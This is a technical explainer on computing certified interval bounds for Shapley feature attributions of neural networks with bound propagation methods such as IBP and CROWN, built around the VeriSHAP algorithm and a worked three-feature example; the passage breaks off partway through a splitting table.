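# Certified bounds on Shapley attributions of neural networks by bound propagation, and their cost compared with exact and sampled values

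## Shapley attributions and what it means to bound them

A Shapley attribution is a number giving one input feature's share of a model's output. When a neural network scores a loan application, the attributions divide the score among the applicant's income, savings, debts and the other input features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying rule in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing explanation methods under that rule and named the result SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

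Exact attributions take a lot of computation because they depend on the network's output for every subset of the features, with replacement values standing in for the features outside the subset. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and sixty have more than 10^18. There is probably no general shortcut, since Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved the problem #P-hard (at least as hard as a large class of counting problems) for networks with sigmoid activations. Most software therefore estimates attributions from a sample of subsets. By default, the kernel explainer in the Python library SHAP evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, and returns one estimate per feature. The library's permutation explainer, which also uses sampling, has a setting for error bounds, but it is off by default, so users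 who accept the defaults don't know how large the errors in their estimates are.

The error can change which features rank highest. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran one SHAP pipeline on the same trained network and the same refused loan applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs they compared.

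Some of that disagreement comes from the replacement values rather than from sampling subsets. Each rerun drew a new set of replacements, and each set defines a different exact answer. The refused applicant had 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which the explainer evaluated at most 1,024. The larger dataset has only ten features, so the budget allowed for all 1,024 subsets, and the changing replacement values probably account for most of the instability there. A better way of handling subsets reduces the sampling error but does not address the choice of replacements.

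An alternative to sampling is to compute an interval that provably contains the exact attribution. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriSHAP, an algorithm that does this for neural networks.

### Coalitions and the value function

Let f be a network with n input features, and let x be an input whose output f(x) we want to explain. A coalition S is the set of features that keep their values from x. The other features take replacement values, because the network needs a value for every feature. The value function v(S) is the network's output on the resulting input.

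The simplest version takes all replacements from a single input z, the baseline:

v(S) = f(x on the features in S, z on the rest)

Common baselines are the all-zeros input and the average of the training data. The other version uses a background dataset D, usually a sample of training inputs, and averages over it:

v(S) = (1/|D|) · Σ f(x on the features in S, z on the rest), summed over every z in D

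A single baseline is a background dataset with one row. Boetius and colleagues use 100 background rows for most of their tabular experiments, an all-zeros baseline for their main image experiment, and the training mean for a comparison of estimators. With 100 rows, evaluating one coalition takes 100 runs of the network.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the attribution for a background dataset equals the average of the attributions computed with each of its rows as the baseline. Averaging the rows first and using the mean as the single baseline generally gives a different answer, though not for linear models.

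Lundberg and Lee's original definition used a conditional value function, which averages the output over the replacement values that are plausible given the features in S. This requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the conditional and background versions agree only when the features are independent. VeriSHAP uses the background version, as does everything below.

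Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, which undercuts the common claim that Shapley attributions are the unique fair answer. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), for example, an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive attributions because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. With a baseline of average values, a person of exactly average height receives an attribution of zero for height, however the model uses height. The exact attribution is therefore defined only once the value function is chosen, and any guarantee applies only to that choice.

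### The Shapley formula

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that does not contain it is the change in value when i joins:

Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This usually depends on which features are already in S. A feature may do nothing by itself and a great deal in company. The Shapley attribution φᵢ settles the matter by averaging over all coalitions without i:

φᵢ = Σ λ(|S|) · Δᵢ(S), with λ(k) = 1/(n · C(n−1, k))

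Here |S| is the number of features in S, and C(n−1, k) is the number of coalitions of size k that can be formed from the other n−1 features. The formula therefore gives each size, from 0 to n−1, the same total weight of 1/n and splits that weight equally among the coalitions of that size. Individual coalitions of different sizes can thus have very different weights. With 60 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/60, while each coalition of 29 features has a weight of about 3 × 10^−19.

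Van den Broeck and colleagues define the same quantity through orderings of the features. All features start at their replacement values and switch to their values from x one at a time. φᵢ is the change in the output when feature i switches, averaged over all n! orderings.

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so φᵢ is a weighted average of the marginal contributions Δᵢ(S) and lies between the smallest and the largest. Any interval that contains every Δᵢ(S) also contains φᵢ, which makes it possible to bound φᵢ without evaluating the coalitions one by one.

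Shapley attributions also have a property called efficiency:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(all features) − v(no features)

The attributions on the left side sum to exactly the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline (or the average output over the background). This holds because the successive changes within any one ordering add up to that whole difference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey call it completeness.

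### A network with three features

A network small enough to check by hand is useful for following the later constructions. It has three inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so a feature equals 1 when it belongs to the coalition and 0 when it does not. The three features give eight possible coalitions.

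| Coalition S | Network input | 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Features 1 and 2 interact through the first neuron, which outputs zero unless both are present. The only effect of feature 3 is to cancel feature 1's contribution through the second neuron.

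With n = 3 the weights are λ(0) = 1/3, λ(1) = 1/6 and λ(2) = 1/3. Each feature has four marginal contributions:

| Feature | Joins no one (weight 1/3) | Joins one other feature (weight 1/6 each) | Joins both others (weight 1/3) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 with {2}, 0 with {3} | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 with {1}, 0 with {3} | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 with {1}, 0 with {2} | −1 | −0.5 |

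For feature 1 the sum is 1/3 + 3/6 + 0 + 2/3 = 1.5. The three attributions add up to 2, which is v({1, 2, 3}) − v(none), as efficiency requires.

But a correct total is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right. An estimator that uses a single ordering gives attributions of 3, 0 and −1 for the order 2, 1, 3, and 0, 2 and 0 for the order 3, 1, 2. Both sets sum to 2, but a different feature has the largest attribution in each. The SHAP library's estimates also always have the correct sum, so a user cannot detect sampling error by adding them up.

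Adding a second background row, (0, 0, 1), changes the attributions for the same network and explained input. Relative to that row alone, feature 3 never changes and gets an attribution of 0, while features 1 and 2 get 1 each. Averaging these with the earlier values gives 1.25, 1.0 and −0.25, so the exact attribution of feature 3 halves in size. The rest of the example uses only the baseline (0, 0, 0).

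### Certified bounds

Certified bounds on φᵢ are numbers L and U proven to satisfy L ≤ φᵢ ≤ U. A method is sound if its intervals always contain the exact value. Tightness is a separate property and a matter of degree. An interval is tight when it is narrow enough to be useful.

A sound interval is easy to find but may be too wide to be useful. Every coalition value in the example lies between 0 and 3, so every marginal contribution lies between −3 and 3, and [−3, 3] is a sound interval for all three attributions. However, it is too wide to show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The interval [1.6, 1.8] for feature 1 is far narrower but unsound, because it excludes the exact value of 1.5.

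The usual measure of tightness is the half-range, (U − L)/2, which is the largest possible error from reporting the midpoint of a sound interval. Boetius and colleagues state it as a percentage of the network output under explanation, and they track how long VeriSHAP takes to reduce it to 10% and then to 1%. The output in the example is 2, so a half-range of 10% is 0.2, as in the interval [1.3, 1.7] for feature 1. Because the percentage is relative to the output rather than the attribution, the same 0.2 is 40% of the size of feature 3's attribution. An interval of [−0.7, −0.3] still proves that feature 3 lowers the output.

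Certified bounds differ from the two more familiar kinds of answer, exact values and estimates. Exact enumeration evaluates every coalition and gives 1.5, so there is nothing left to bound. An estimator gives a value such as 1.4, ideally with a confidence interval, typically at the 95% level.

Such confidence intervals do exist for Shapley attributions, and a fair comparison has to include them. Boetius and colleagues point out that a run of an estimator gives no indication of its variance. This is true of the default tools, but several groups have worked on the gap:

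- Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derive uncertainty estimates for the kernel method and use them to decide when to stop sampling.
- *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats a background attribution as an average over single-baseline attributions and computes its standard error.
- The software package *shapr* (2025) keeps adding coalitions until the estimated standard deviations are small enough.

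Unlike a certified bound, a 95% confidence interval misses the true value in about one run in twenty even when its assumptions hold, so someone who computes separate intervals for twenty features should expect roughly one miss. The assumptions can also fail. Covert and Lee's intervals rely on a normal approximation that becomes accurate as the sample grows, and for the original version of the kernel method they have to approximate the variance using an empirical regularity.

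A sampled attribution can be wrong even when its measured spread is zero, as the three-feature network shows. Feature 3 changes the output by −1 in three of the six orderings and by nothing in the other three. An estimator that draws three orderings independently has a one in four chance of getting the same value each time. It would then report either −1 or 0, with zero spread, for an attribution of −0.5. In practice nobody would stop at three draws, and SHAP's permutation explainer does better here because it runs each ordering forwards and backwards, which gives exact values when features interact only in pairs. But the same error can occur on a larger scale when a feature matters only in coalitions that the sample rarely reaches. A certified interval has to account for all coalitions, not only the sampled ones that determine the measured spread.

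Boetius and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply neural network verification to exact Shapley values. Verification means proving that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in some region, for example that no small change to an image alters its label. Other researchers had already used verifiers to produce explanations directly related to this kind of robustness. Shapley attributions are harder to handle with verifiers because coalitions are discrete, the value function is an average, and the formula has exponentially many terms. VeriSHAP deals with this by bounding whole groups of coalitions at once. The lower and upper bounds start far apart and tighten as it splits the groups into smaller ones, and with enough time they meet at the exact attribution.

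## Bounding the network's output over many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP uses bound propagation, a family of methods that take a range for each network input and compute, layer by layer, a range that provably contains the output. These methods need inputs that vary continuously within intervals. Coalitions are discrete, so Boetius and colleagues represent each one as a vector of zeros and ones, then also allow values between 0 and 1.

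### From coalitions to a box

A mask m has one entry per feature: mⱼ = 1 if feature j belongs to the coalition and mⱼ = 0 if it does not. With a baseline z, the network's input for that coalition is

m·x + (1 − m)·z

where the multiplication works entry by entry. An entry of 1 selects the value from x and an entry of 0 selects the value from z. In the three-feature network the mask is the same as the network's input, so the coalition {1, 3} has the mask (1, 0, 1).

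VeriSHAP works on branches, where a branch is the set of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others. Included features have a mask entry of 1, excluded features have an entry of 0, and the remaining entries are free. A branch with k free features contains 2^k coalitions, or about a trillion when k is 40. Letting each free entry take any value in [0, 1] turns the branch into a box with these coalitions at its corners. A single pass of bound propagation over the box then gives a lower and an upper bound on the network's output that hold for every coalition in the branch.

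Only the corners of the box correspond to coalitions. A mask entry of 0.5 for income gives the network an income halfway between the applicant's and the baseline's. Bounding the output over the whole box instead of only its corners is known as relaxation. It is safe because a bound that holds on the whole box also holds at its corners, but it can make the bounds wider. For example, with an explained input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the one-feature network ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 for both coalitions. Its output rises to 0.5 at the halfway point, so the exact range over the box is [0, 0.5].

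For images, one mask entry can control a whole block of pixels. Boetius and colleagues divide the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 64 blocks, so their mask has 64 entries.

Bounding a marginal contribution takes two copies of the network. One copy receives the mask with entry i set to 1, the other receives it with entry i set to 0, and all other entries are the same in both. Bound propagation can handle the difference between the two outputs as if it came from one larger network. For feature 2 of the running example, the copies compute:

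- with feature 2: 2·ReLU(m₁) + ReLU(m₁ − m₃)
- without feature 2: 2·ReLU(m₁ − 1) + ReLU(m₁ − m₃)

The term 2·ReLU(m₁ − 1) is always zero because m₁ never exceeds 1, and the two ReLU(m₁ − m₃) terms cancel. That leaves Δ₂ = 2·m₁, which ranges over [0, 2]. Bounding methods have to process the network one layer at a time, and they differ in how much of the cancellation they preserve.

### Interval bound propagation

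Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one interval per neuron forward through the network. It needs only two rules.

The first rule is for linear layers, where a neuron computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b from inputs hⱼ with known ranges [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The smallest possible sum uses the lower end lⱼ wherever the weight is positive and the upper end uⱼ wherever it is negative:

lower = Σ wⱼ·lⱼ (positive weights) + Σ wⱼ·uⱼ (negative weights) + b

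upper = Σ wⱼ·uⱼ (positive weights) + Σ wⱼ·lⱼ (negative weights) + b

The second rule is for ReLU. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of the input range [l, u] gives the output range [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both ends also works for other non-decreasing activations, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so the first rule covers them.

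Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write the linear rule in terms of midpoints and half-widths. In that form, a layer requires two matrix products, one for the midpoints and one for the half-widths, instead of the one required for an ordinary evaluation. Bounding a branch of any size with IBP therefore takes roughly as much computation as evaluating two coalitions.

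IBP gives exact bounds on the value function of the running example. With all three mask entries free, m₁ + m₂ − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so the first neuron contributes [0, 2] after ReLU and the factor of 2, and the second contributes [0, 1]. The sum is [0, 3], which is the range of the eight coalition values.

The marginal contribution of feature 2 turns out worse:

| Quantity | Copy with feature 2 | Copy without feature 2 |
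|---|---|---|
| Input to the first neuron | m₁, in [0, 1] | m₁ − 1, in [−1, 0] |
| First neuron's contribution, 2·ReLU | [0, 2] | [0, 0] |
| Input to the second neuron | m₁ − m₃, in [−1, 1] | m₁ − m₃, in [−1, 1] |
| Second neuron's contribution, ReLU | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Value v | [0, 3] | [0, 1] |

The lowest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 3 − 0 = 3. IBP therefore gives [−1, 3], twice as wide as the true range of [0, 2].

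The excess comes from ReLU(m₁ − m₃), which appears in both copies. The upper bound of 3 could be reached only if this term were 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, which is impossible because it is the same number in both. An interval gives the range of a quantity but not how that quantity varies with others. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, and it can arise whenever a variable reaches the output along more than one path.

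It can arise even before the first layer. Suppose the applicant is 40 years old and the baseline age is 30. Bounding m·40 + (1 − m)·30 term by term gives [0, 40] + [0, 30] = [0, 70]. Rewriting the expression as 30 + 10·m, where the mask entry m appears only once, gives the correct range of [30, 40]. This rewriting isn't possible deeper in the network, where every neuron depends on the same inputs through many paths.

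Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured the size of this effect on six networks with input intervals 0.02 wide. They compared the output widths from plain interval arithmetic with those from a symbolic method that stores each neuron as a linear function. The symbolic method reduced the average width from 4.7 to 0.62 on the smallest network, which had three layers of 50 neurons, and from 1,089 to 1.2 on a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. It took about five times as long on a GPU, but both methods took under five milliseconds. Shapley calculations usually involve much wider boxes, because a free feature ranges from its baseline value to its value in x.

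### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation replaces the two numbers per neuron with two linear functions of the inputs, one below the neuron's output and one above it. When one linear function is subtracted from another, terms in the same inputs can cancel, which is not possible with intervals.

Linear layers cause no error at all under this approach, so ReLU is the only obstacle. Let t be the input to a ReLU neuron, with a known range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron simply outputs t. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are exactly linear. If l < 0 < u, the range crosses zero and the function bends inside it, so two straight lines have to enclose the bend:

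- upper line: u(t − l)/(u − l), which joins the function's values at the two ends of the range
- lower line: α·t, for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line is farthest from the true function at t = 0, where it lies u·|l|/(u − l) above it. For the range [−1, 1] that gap is 0.5. The gap is much smaller when a neuron's range only just crosses zero, and for [−0.1, 1] it is about 0.09.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, proved how to combine these lines into bounds for a network of any depth. The procedure runs backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, one replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the inputs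 to that layer, and those inputs are in turn linear functions of the layer before. Substituting them in, collecting terms and repeating the replacement eventually leaves a linear function of the mask entries alone:

c₀ + c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ

The linear upper bound reaches its maximum over the box when each free entry is 1 if its coefficient is positive and 0 if it is negative. The lower bound works the same way with the two kinds of line swapped. Because the maximum is always at a corner of the box, which corresponds to an actual coalition, the relaxation does not loosen the bound in this last step.

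For feature 2 of the example, the calculation with α = 0.5 runs as follows.

1. The ranges in the table above show which neurons cross zero. The first neuron's input is in [0, 1] with feature 2 and in [−1, 0] without it, so its ReLU equals m₁ in one copy and 0 in the other. Only the second neuron crosses zero, with t = m₁ − m₃ in [−1, 1].
2. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (t + 1)/2 = 0.5t + 0.5 and the lower line is 0.5t.
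3. The upper bound on Δ₂ uses the upper line for the copy with feature 2 and the lower line for the copy that gets subtracted: 2m₁ + (0.5t + 0.5) − 0.5t = 2m₁ + 0.5.
4. The lower bound swaps the lines: 2m₁ + 0.5t − (0.5t + 0.5) = 2m₁ − 0.5.
5. Since m₁ lies in [0, 1], the upper function is at most 2.5 and the lower function is at least −0.5.

The result is [−0.5, 2.5], which has a width of 3, compared with 4 for IBP and 2 for the true range. The mask entry m₃ has dropped out, as it should, because feature 3 has no influence on Δ₂. The remaining excess comes from the gap of 0.5 between the two lines, because the calculation still lets each copy of ReLU(t) lie anywhere between its lines, independently of the other copy. No choice of α can remove this excess, because at t = 0 the upper line is 0.5 too high whatever the lower line is. So although feature 2 never lowers the output, neither IBP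 nor linear bounds prove it.

Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh need different lines, so Zhang and Weng's method uses tangents and lines through the end points of the curve. In their experiments, this added about 20% to the computing time for ReLU networks.

### CROWN, CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN

The linear method needs a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines, and a slope α for each neuron whose range crosses zero. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN differ in how they obtain the ranges and slopes.

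CROWN, the 2018 method, finds the range of each hidden neuron by the same backward substitution that it uses for the output, working layer by layer from the first. This gives tight ranges, but every layer requires its own passes back to the input. For a network with d layers of w neurons each and w outputs, the time grows as d²·w³. CROWN sets the lower line's slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between that line and the ReLU function.

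An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the slope u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. On image classifiers with four to seven layers, CROWN certified robustness to input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long to run. CROWN could compute bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed CROWN-IBP for training robust networks, where the bounds have to be recomputed at every step. It gets the hidden ranges from IBP and uses backward substitution only once, from the output. The computation in the backward pass is proportional to the number of outputs, which suits Shapley attributions because they usually explain a single output.

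In deep networks, CROWN-IBP gives wider hidden ranges than CROWN because it computes them with interval arithmetic, so more neurons appear to cross zero and the gaps between their upper and lower lines are larger. In a network with one hidden layer, the ranges are no wider, because each hidden neuron's input is a linear function of the mask, and interval arithmetic is exact for such a function as long as each mask entry appears once. The two methods therefore give the same result on the three-feature network if they use the same slopes.

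α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so one can stop the optimisation at any point and keep the best bound so far. But each improvement step needs another pass through the network.

In the running example, the bounds on Δ₂ depend on the slope of the lower line. When the range is [−1, 1], every slope leaves the same area between the lower line and the ReLU, and CROWN's rule gives a slope of 1. The upper function for Δ₂ is then 1.5m₁ + 0.5m₃ + 0.5, with a maximum of 2.5, and the lower function is 2.5m₁ − 0.5m₃ − 0.5, with a minimum of −1. A slope of 0 gives [−0.5, 3] instead. Only α = 0.5 gives the tighter bound on both sides, [−0.5, 2.5].

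| Method | Ranges of hidden neurons | Slope α | Relative cost | Bounds on Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals carried forward | None | Lowest | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fixed rule | One extra backward pass | [−1, 2.5] with CROWN's rule |
| CROWN | Backward substitution for every layer | Fixed rule | High in deep or wide networks | [−1, 2.5] |
| α-CROWN | Linear bounds, which it can also optimise | Optimised | Many repeated passes | [−0.5, 2.5] |

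Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. When bounding the example's value function over all eight coalitions, CROWN's rule picks a slope of 1 for both neurons. The linear lower bound is then 2(m₁ + m₂ − 1) + (m₁ − m₃), which falls to −3 at the mask (0, 0, 1). IBP gives the exact lower bound of 0, as would a slope of 0 for both neurons.

IBP bounds can also be tighter than linear bounds on a large scale when a network has been trained to have tight IBP bounds. Zhang and Chen's group trained digit classifiers that way and then tried to prove them robust to pixel changes of up to 0.3. IBP failed to verify 10.7% of the test images, and CROWN failed on 65.3%. For ordinarily trained networks, linear bounds are typically much tighter. One can also compute both intervals and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, since the overlap of two sound intervals is sound.

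VeriSHAP uses CROWN-IBP by default. In the paper's comparison on six tabular datasets, CROWN ran out of memory on every network, even on a 48 GB GPU. α-CROWN gave the tightest bounds for each branch but took longer to compute them.

Since then, verification tools have continued to build on the same methods. An annual competition gives each tool a set of networks, input regions and properties to prove or refute within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported eleven teams and 24 benchmarks.

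α,β-CROWN, a descendant of the methods above, won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. Vibecheck, which also optimises ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Both tools also split the problem into smaller regions when the bounds are inconclusive. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) explains that bound propagation alone can fail to prove a true statement, and that splitting guarantees an eventual answer. One competition entry, SuperSimple, does no splitting. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN followed by α-CROWN. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting may not explain the entire gap.

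VeriSHAP could adopt a better propagation method without changing the rest of the algorithm, but a method that does well in the competition may not give tight Shapley bounds. Many of the competition's image problems allow only tiny changes to each pixel, between 1/255 and 8/255 in one of the harder benchmarks, whereas a free mask entry can move a pixel from black to white. Even with the benchmark's small changes, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 candidate problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each when the benchmark's designer ran it.

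### Averaging over a background dataset

So far each box has had a single baseline. For a background dataset D, Boetius and colleagues bound the network's output separately for each row z and then average the lower bounds and the upper bounds:

(1/|D|) · Σ lower(z) ≤ v(S) ≤ (1/|D|) · Σ upper(z)

The inequality holds for every coalition S in the branch, because it holds for each row before averaging.

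The second background row from the earlier example, (0, 0, 1), fixes feature 3 at 1, so the second neuron's input is m₁ − 1 and its output is always 0. Both IBP and linear bounds then give the exact range for Δ₂, [0, 2]. Averaging this with the earlier results gives [−0.5, 2.5] for IBP and [−0.25, 2.25] for linear bounds with α = 0.5. The looseness is halved because it comes only from the first row.

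Averaging can also loosen the bounds. Suppose the output is m₁ for one row and 1 − m₁ for another. Each has a range of [0, 1], so the averaged bounds are also [0, 1]. But the true average, 0.5·m₁ + 0.5·(1 − m₁), is 0.5 for every coalition. Linear methods can avoid this loss by averaging the linear functions before evaluating them.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of background rows. VeriSHAP normally processes 4,096 branches at a time, so with 100 rows it computes about 410,000 sets of bounds per batch. This helps to explain why memory becomes a problem even for small networks. Exact evaluation slows down by the same factor, so a larger background dataset does not by itself change which approach is faster.

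### Relaxation and propagation as sources of looseness

Bounds on the value function can be too wide because the relaxation includes masks that are not coalitions, and because the propagation method overestimates the network's range on the relaxed box. A better propagation method can reduce only the second source of looseness.

Boetius and colleagues separated the two on three tabular datasets: Adult, Obesity and German, with 12, 16 and 20 features. For each one they computed three ranges for the value function with a single baseline:

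- the true range over all coalitions, by enumerating them
- the true range over the relaxed box, using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slow optimisation method
- the initial range from CROWN-IBP

The first two ranges were almost identical. The relaxation added so little width that its bar is barely visible in the paper's chart, and CROWN-IBP accounted for nearly all the excess.

One likely reason is that a network's highest and lowest outputs on such a box often occur at or near a corner. In the three-feature network they always do, so the relaxation adds no excess there. Counterexamples like the one-feature network above arise only when the output peaks between the baseline value and the explained value. The German network has a single hidden layer of eight neurons, whose ranges should already be exact or nearly so, and most of its excess probably comes from the lines around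 each ReLU.

The networks in this test had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the measurement covered the value function rather than marginal contributions. Enumeration was feasible only because there were at most 20 features. The relaxation may therefore not be as harmless for image networks with 64 blocks of pixels. For small tabular networks, the result suggests that tighter propagation would help a lot, while handling zeros and ones exactly would add little.

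Even perfect propagation would not determine an attribution exactly. The exact range of Δ₂ over all coalitions is [0, 2], while the attribution of feature 2 is 1.0. Narrowing the interval further requires separating the coalitions that contain feature 1 from those that do not.

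## Turning output bounds into Shapley bounds and tightening them by splitting

That one separation is enough for feature 2. Its marginal contribution is 2·m₁, which is 2 for coalitions that contain feature 1 and 0 for the others. Each group has half of the total Shapley weight, so the attribution is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1.

VeriSHAP applies the same idea to any network. It takes a weighted average of the bounds on each branch and, if the result is too wide, splits some of the branches in two. This is a branch and bound search. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) had already used this method to bound probabilities over a network's outputs, and VeriSHAP has much the same structure.

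### Combining the bounds from different branches

Take one feature i and all the coalitions that do not contain it. Suppose a collection of branches covers these coalitions, with each coalition in exactly one branch. For each branch B, bound propagation gives numbers lower(B) and upper(B) that enclose Δᵢ(S) for every coalition S in the branch. Let Λ(B) be the branch weight, the sum of the Shapley weights of its coalitions. Theorem 3.1 of the VeriSHAP paper then gives bounds on the attribution:

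Σ Λ(B) · lower(B) ≤ φᵢ ≤ Σ Λ(B) · upper(B)

The attribution is the sum of λ(|S|)·Δᵢ(S) over all coalitions S. Because the weights λ(|S|) are positive, replacing each Δᵢ(S) with the lower bound of its branch, lower(B), cannot increase the sum. The weights in a branch add up to Λ(B), so its coalitions then contribute Λ(B)·lower(B) in total. The same argument proves the upper bound.

The final interval is sound as long as the branch bounds are, so one could use IBP on some branches and linear bounds on others. Its width is the sum of Λ(B) · (upper(B) − lower(B)) over the branches B, so loose bounds on a branch with a small weight Λ(B) add little to it.

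### The weight of a branch

In a network with 60 features, a branch that fixes ten features besides i still contains 2^49 coalitions. Adding up their weights one at a time would defeat the purpose, but there is a formula. If a branch includes r features and fixes s in total, so that it excludes s − r, its weight is

Λ = 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r))

Feature i does not count towards r or s. When nothing is fixed, r and s are both 0 and the weight is 1.

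The derivation uses the beta integral, a standard result that holds for all whole numbers a and b from zero upwards:

∫ t^a · (1 − t)^b dt = a! · b!/(a + b + 1)!, with t running from 0 to 1

1. Setting a = k and b = n − 1 − k makes the right-hand side k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!, which is another way to write λ(k). The weight of a coalition of size k is therefore the integral of t^k · (1 − t)^(n−1−k).
2. The branch has n − 1 − s free features. A coalition that contains j of them has size r + j, and there are C(n−1−s, j) such coalitions. Adding up their integrals and taking out the common factor gives Λ = ∫ t^r · (1 − t)^(s−r) · [Σ C(n−1−s, j) · t^j · (1 − t)^(n−1−s−j)] dt, where the sum runs over j.
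3. By the binomial theorem, the expression in square brackets equals (t + 1 − t)^(n−1−s), which is 1.
4. What remains is the beta integral with a = r and b = s − r. Its value is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!, which equals 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)).

In the game theorist Guillermo Owen's version of the Shapley formula, t is the probability that each feature other than i joins the coalition, independently of the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is its expected marginal contribution, averaged over all t between 0 and 1 (*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The factor t^r · (1 − t)^(s−r) is the probability that the fixed features are in or out of the coalition as the branch specifies. The square brackets contain the total probability of all possible combinations of the free features, which is 1.

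Defining the Shapley value through random orderings, as *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) also does, gives the same formula without an integral. The branch weight is then the probability that all r included features come before i and all s − r excluded features come after it. These features and i can appear in (s + 1)! orders, and r!(s − r)! of those meet this condition, so the weight is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!.

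The formula no longer contains n, the total number of features, so a branch with three fixed features has the same weight in a network with ten inputs as in one with a thousand. The weight does depend heavily on how many of the fixed features are included and how many are excluded. With ten fixed features, a branch that includes all ten has a weight of 1/11, while a branch that includes five and excludes five has a weight of 1/2,772, although both contain the same number of coalitions.

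When VeriSHAP splits a branch on a free feature, it does not have to evaluate the formula again. It multiplies the old weight by a factor:

- (r + 1)/(s + 2) for the half that includes the feature
- (s + 1 − r)/(s + 2) for the half that excludes it

The two factors add up to 1, so splitting preserves the total weight. They also follow from counting orderings. If feature i and the s fixed features are arranged in a row with i in position r + 1, the new feature can go into any of s + 2 gaps, of which r + 1 are before i and s + 1 − r are after it. Because the update takes only one multiplication per branch, VeriSHAP can apply it to thousands of branches at a time on a GPU.

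### Splitting in the three-feature network

Feature 1 of the running example shows the whole calculation with IBP. The two copies of the network compute:

- with feature 1: 2·ReLU(m₂) + ReLU(1 − m₃)
- without feature 1: 2·ReLU(m₂ − 1) + ReLU(−m₃)

The copy without feature 1 always outputs 0, because neither m₂ − 1 nor −m₃ can be positive. The other copy's output depends on which of features 2 and 3 are present.

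| Stage | Branch | Weight | IBP bounds on Δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all coalitions without feature 1 | 1 | [0, 3] |
| After splitting on feature 2 | with 2 | 1/2 | [2, 3] |
| | without 2 | 1/2 | [0, 1] |
| After splitting on feature 3 | with 2 and 3 | 1/3 | [2, 2] |
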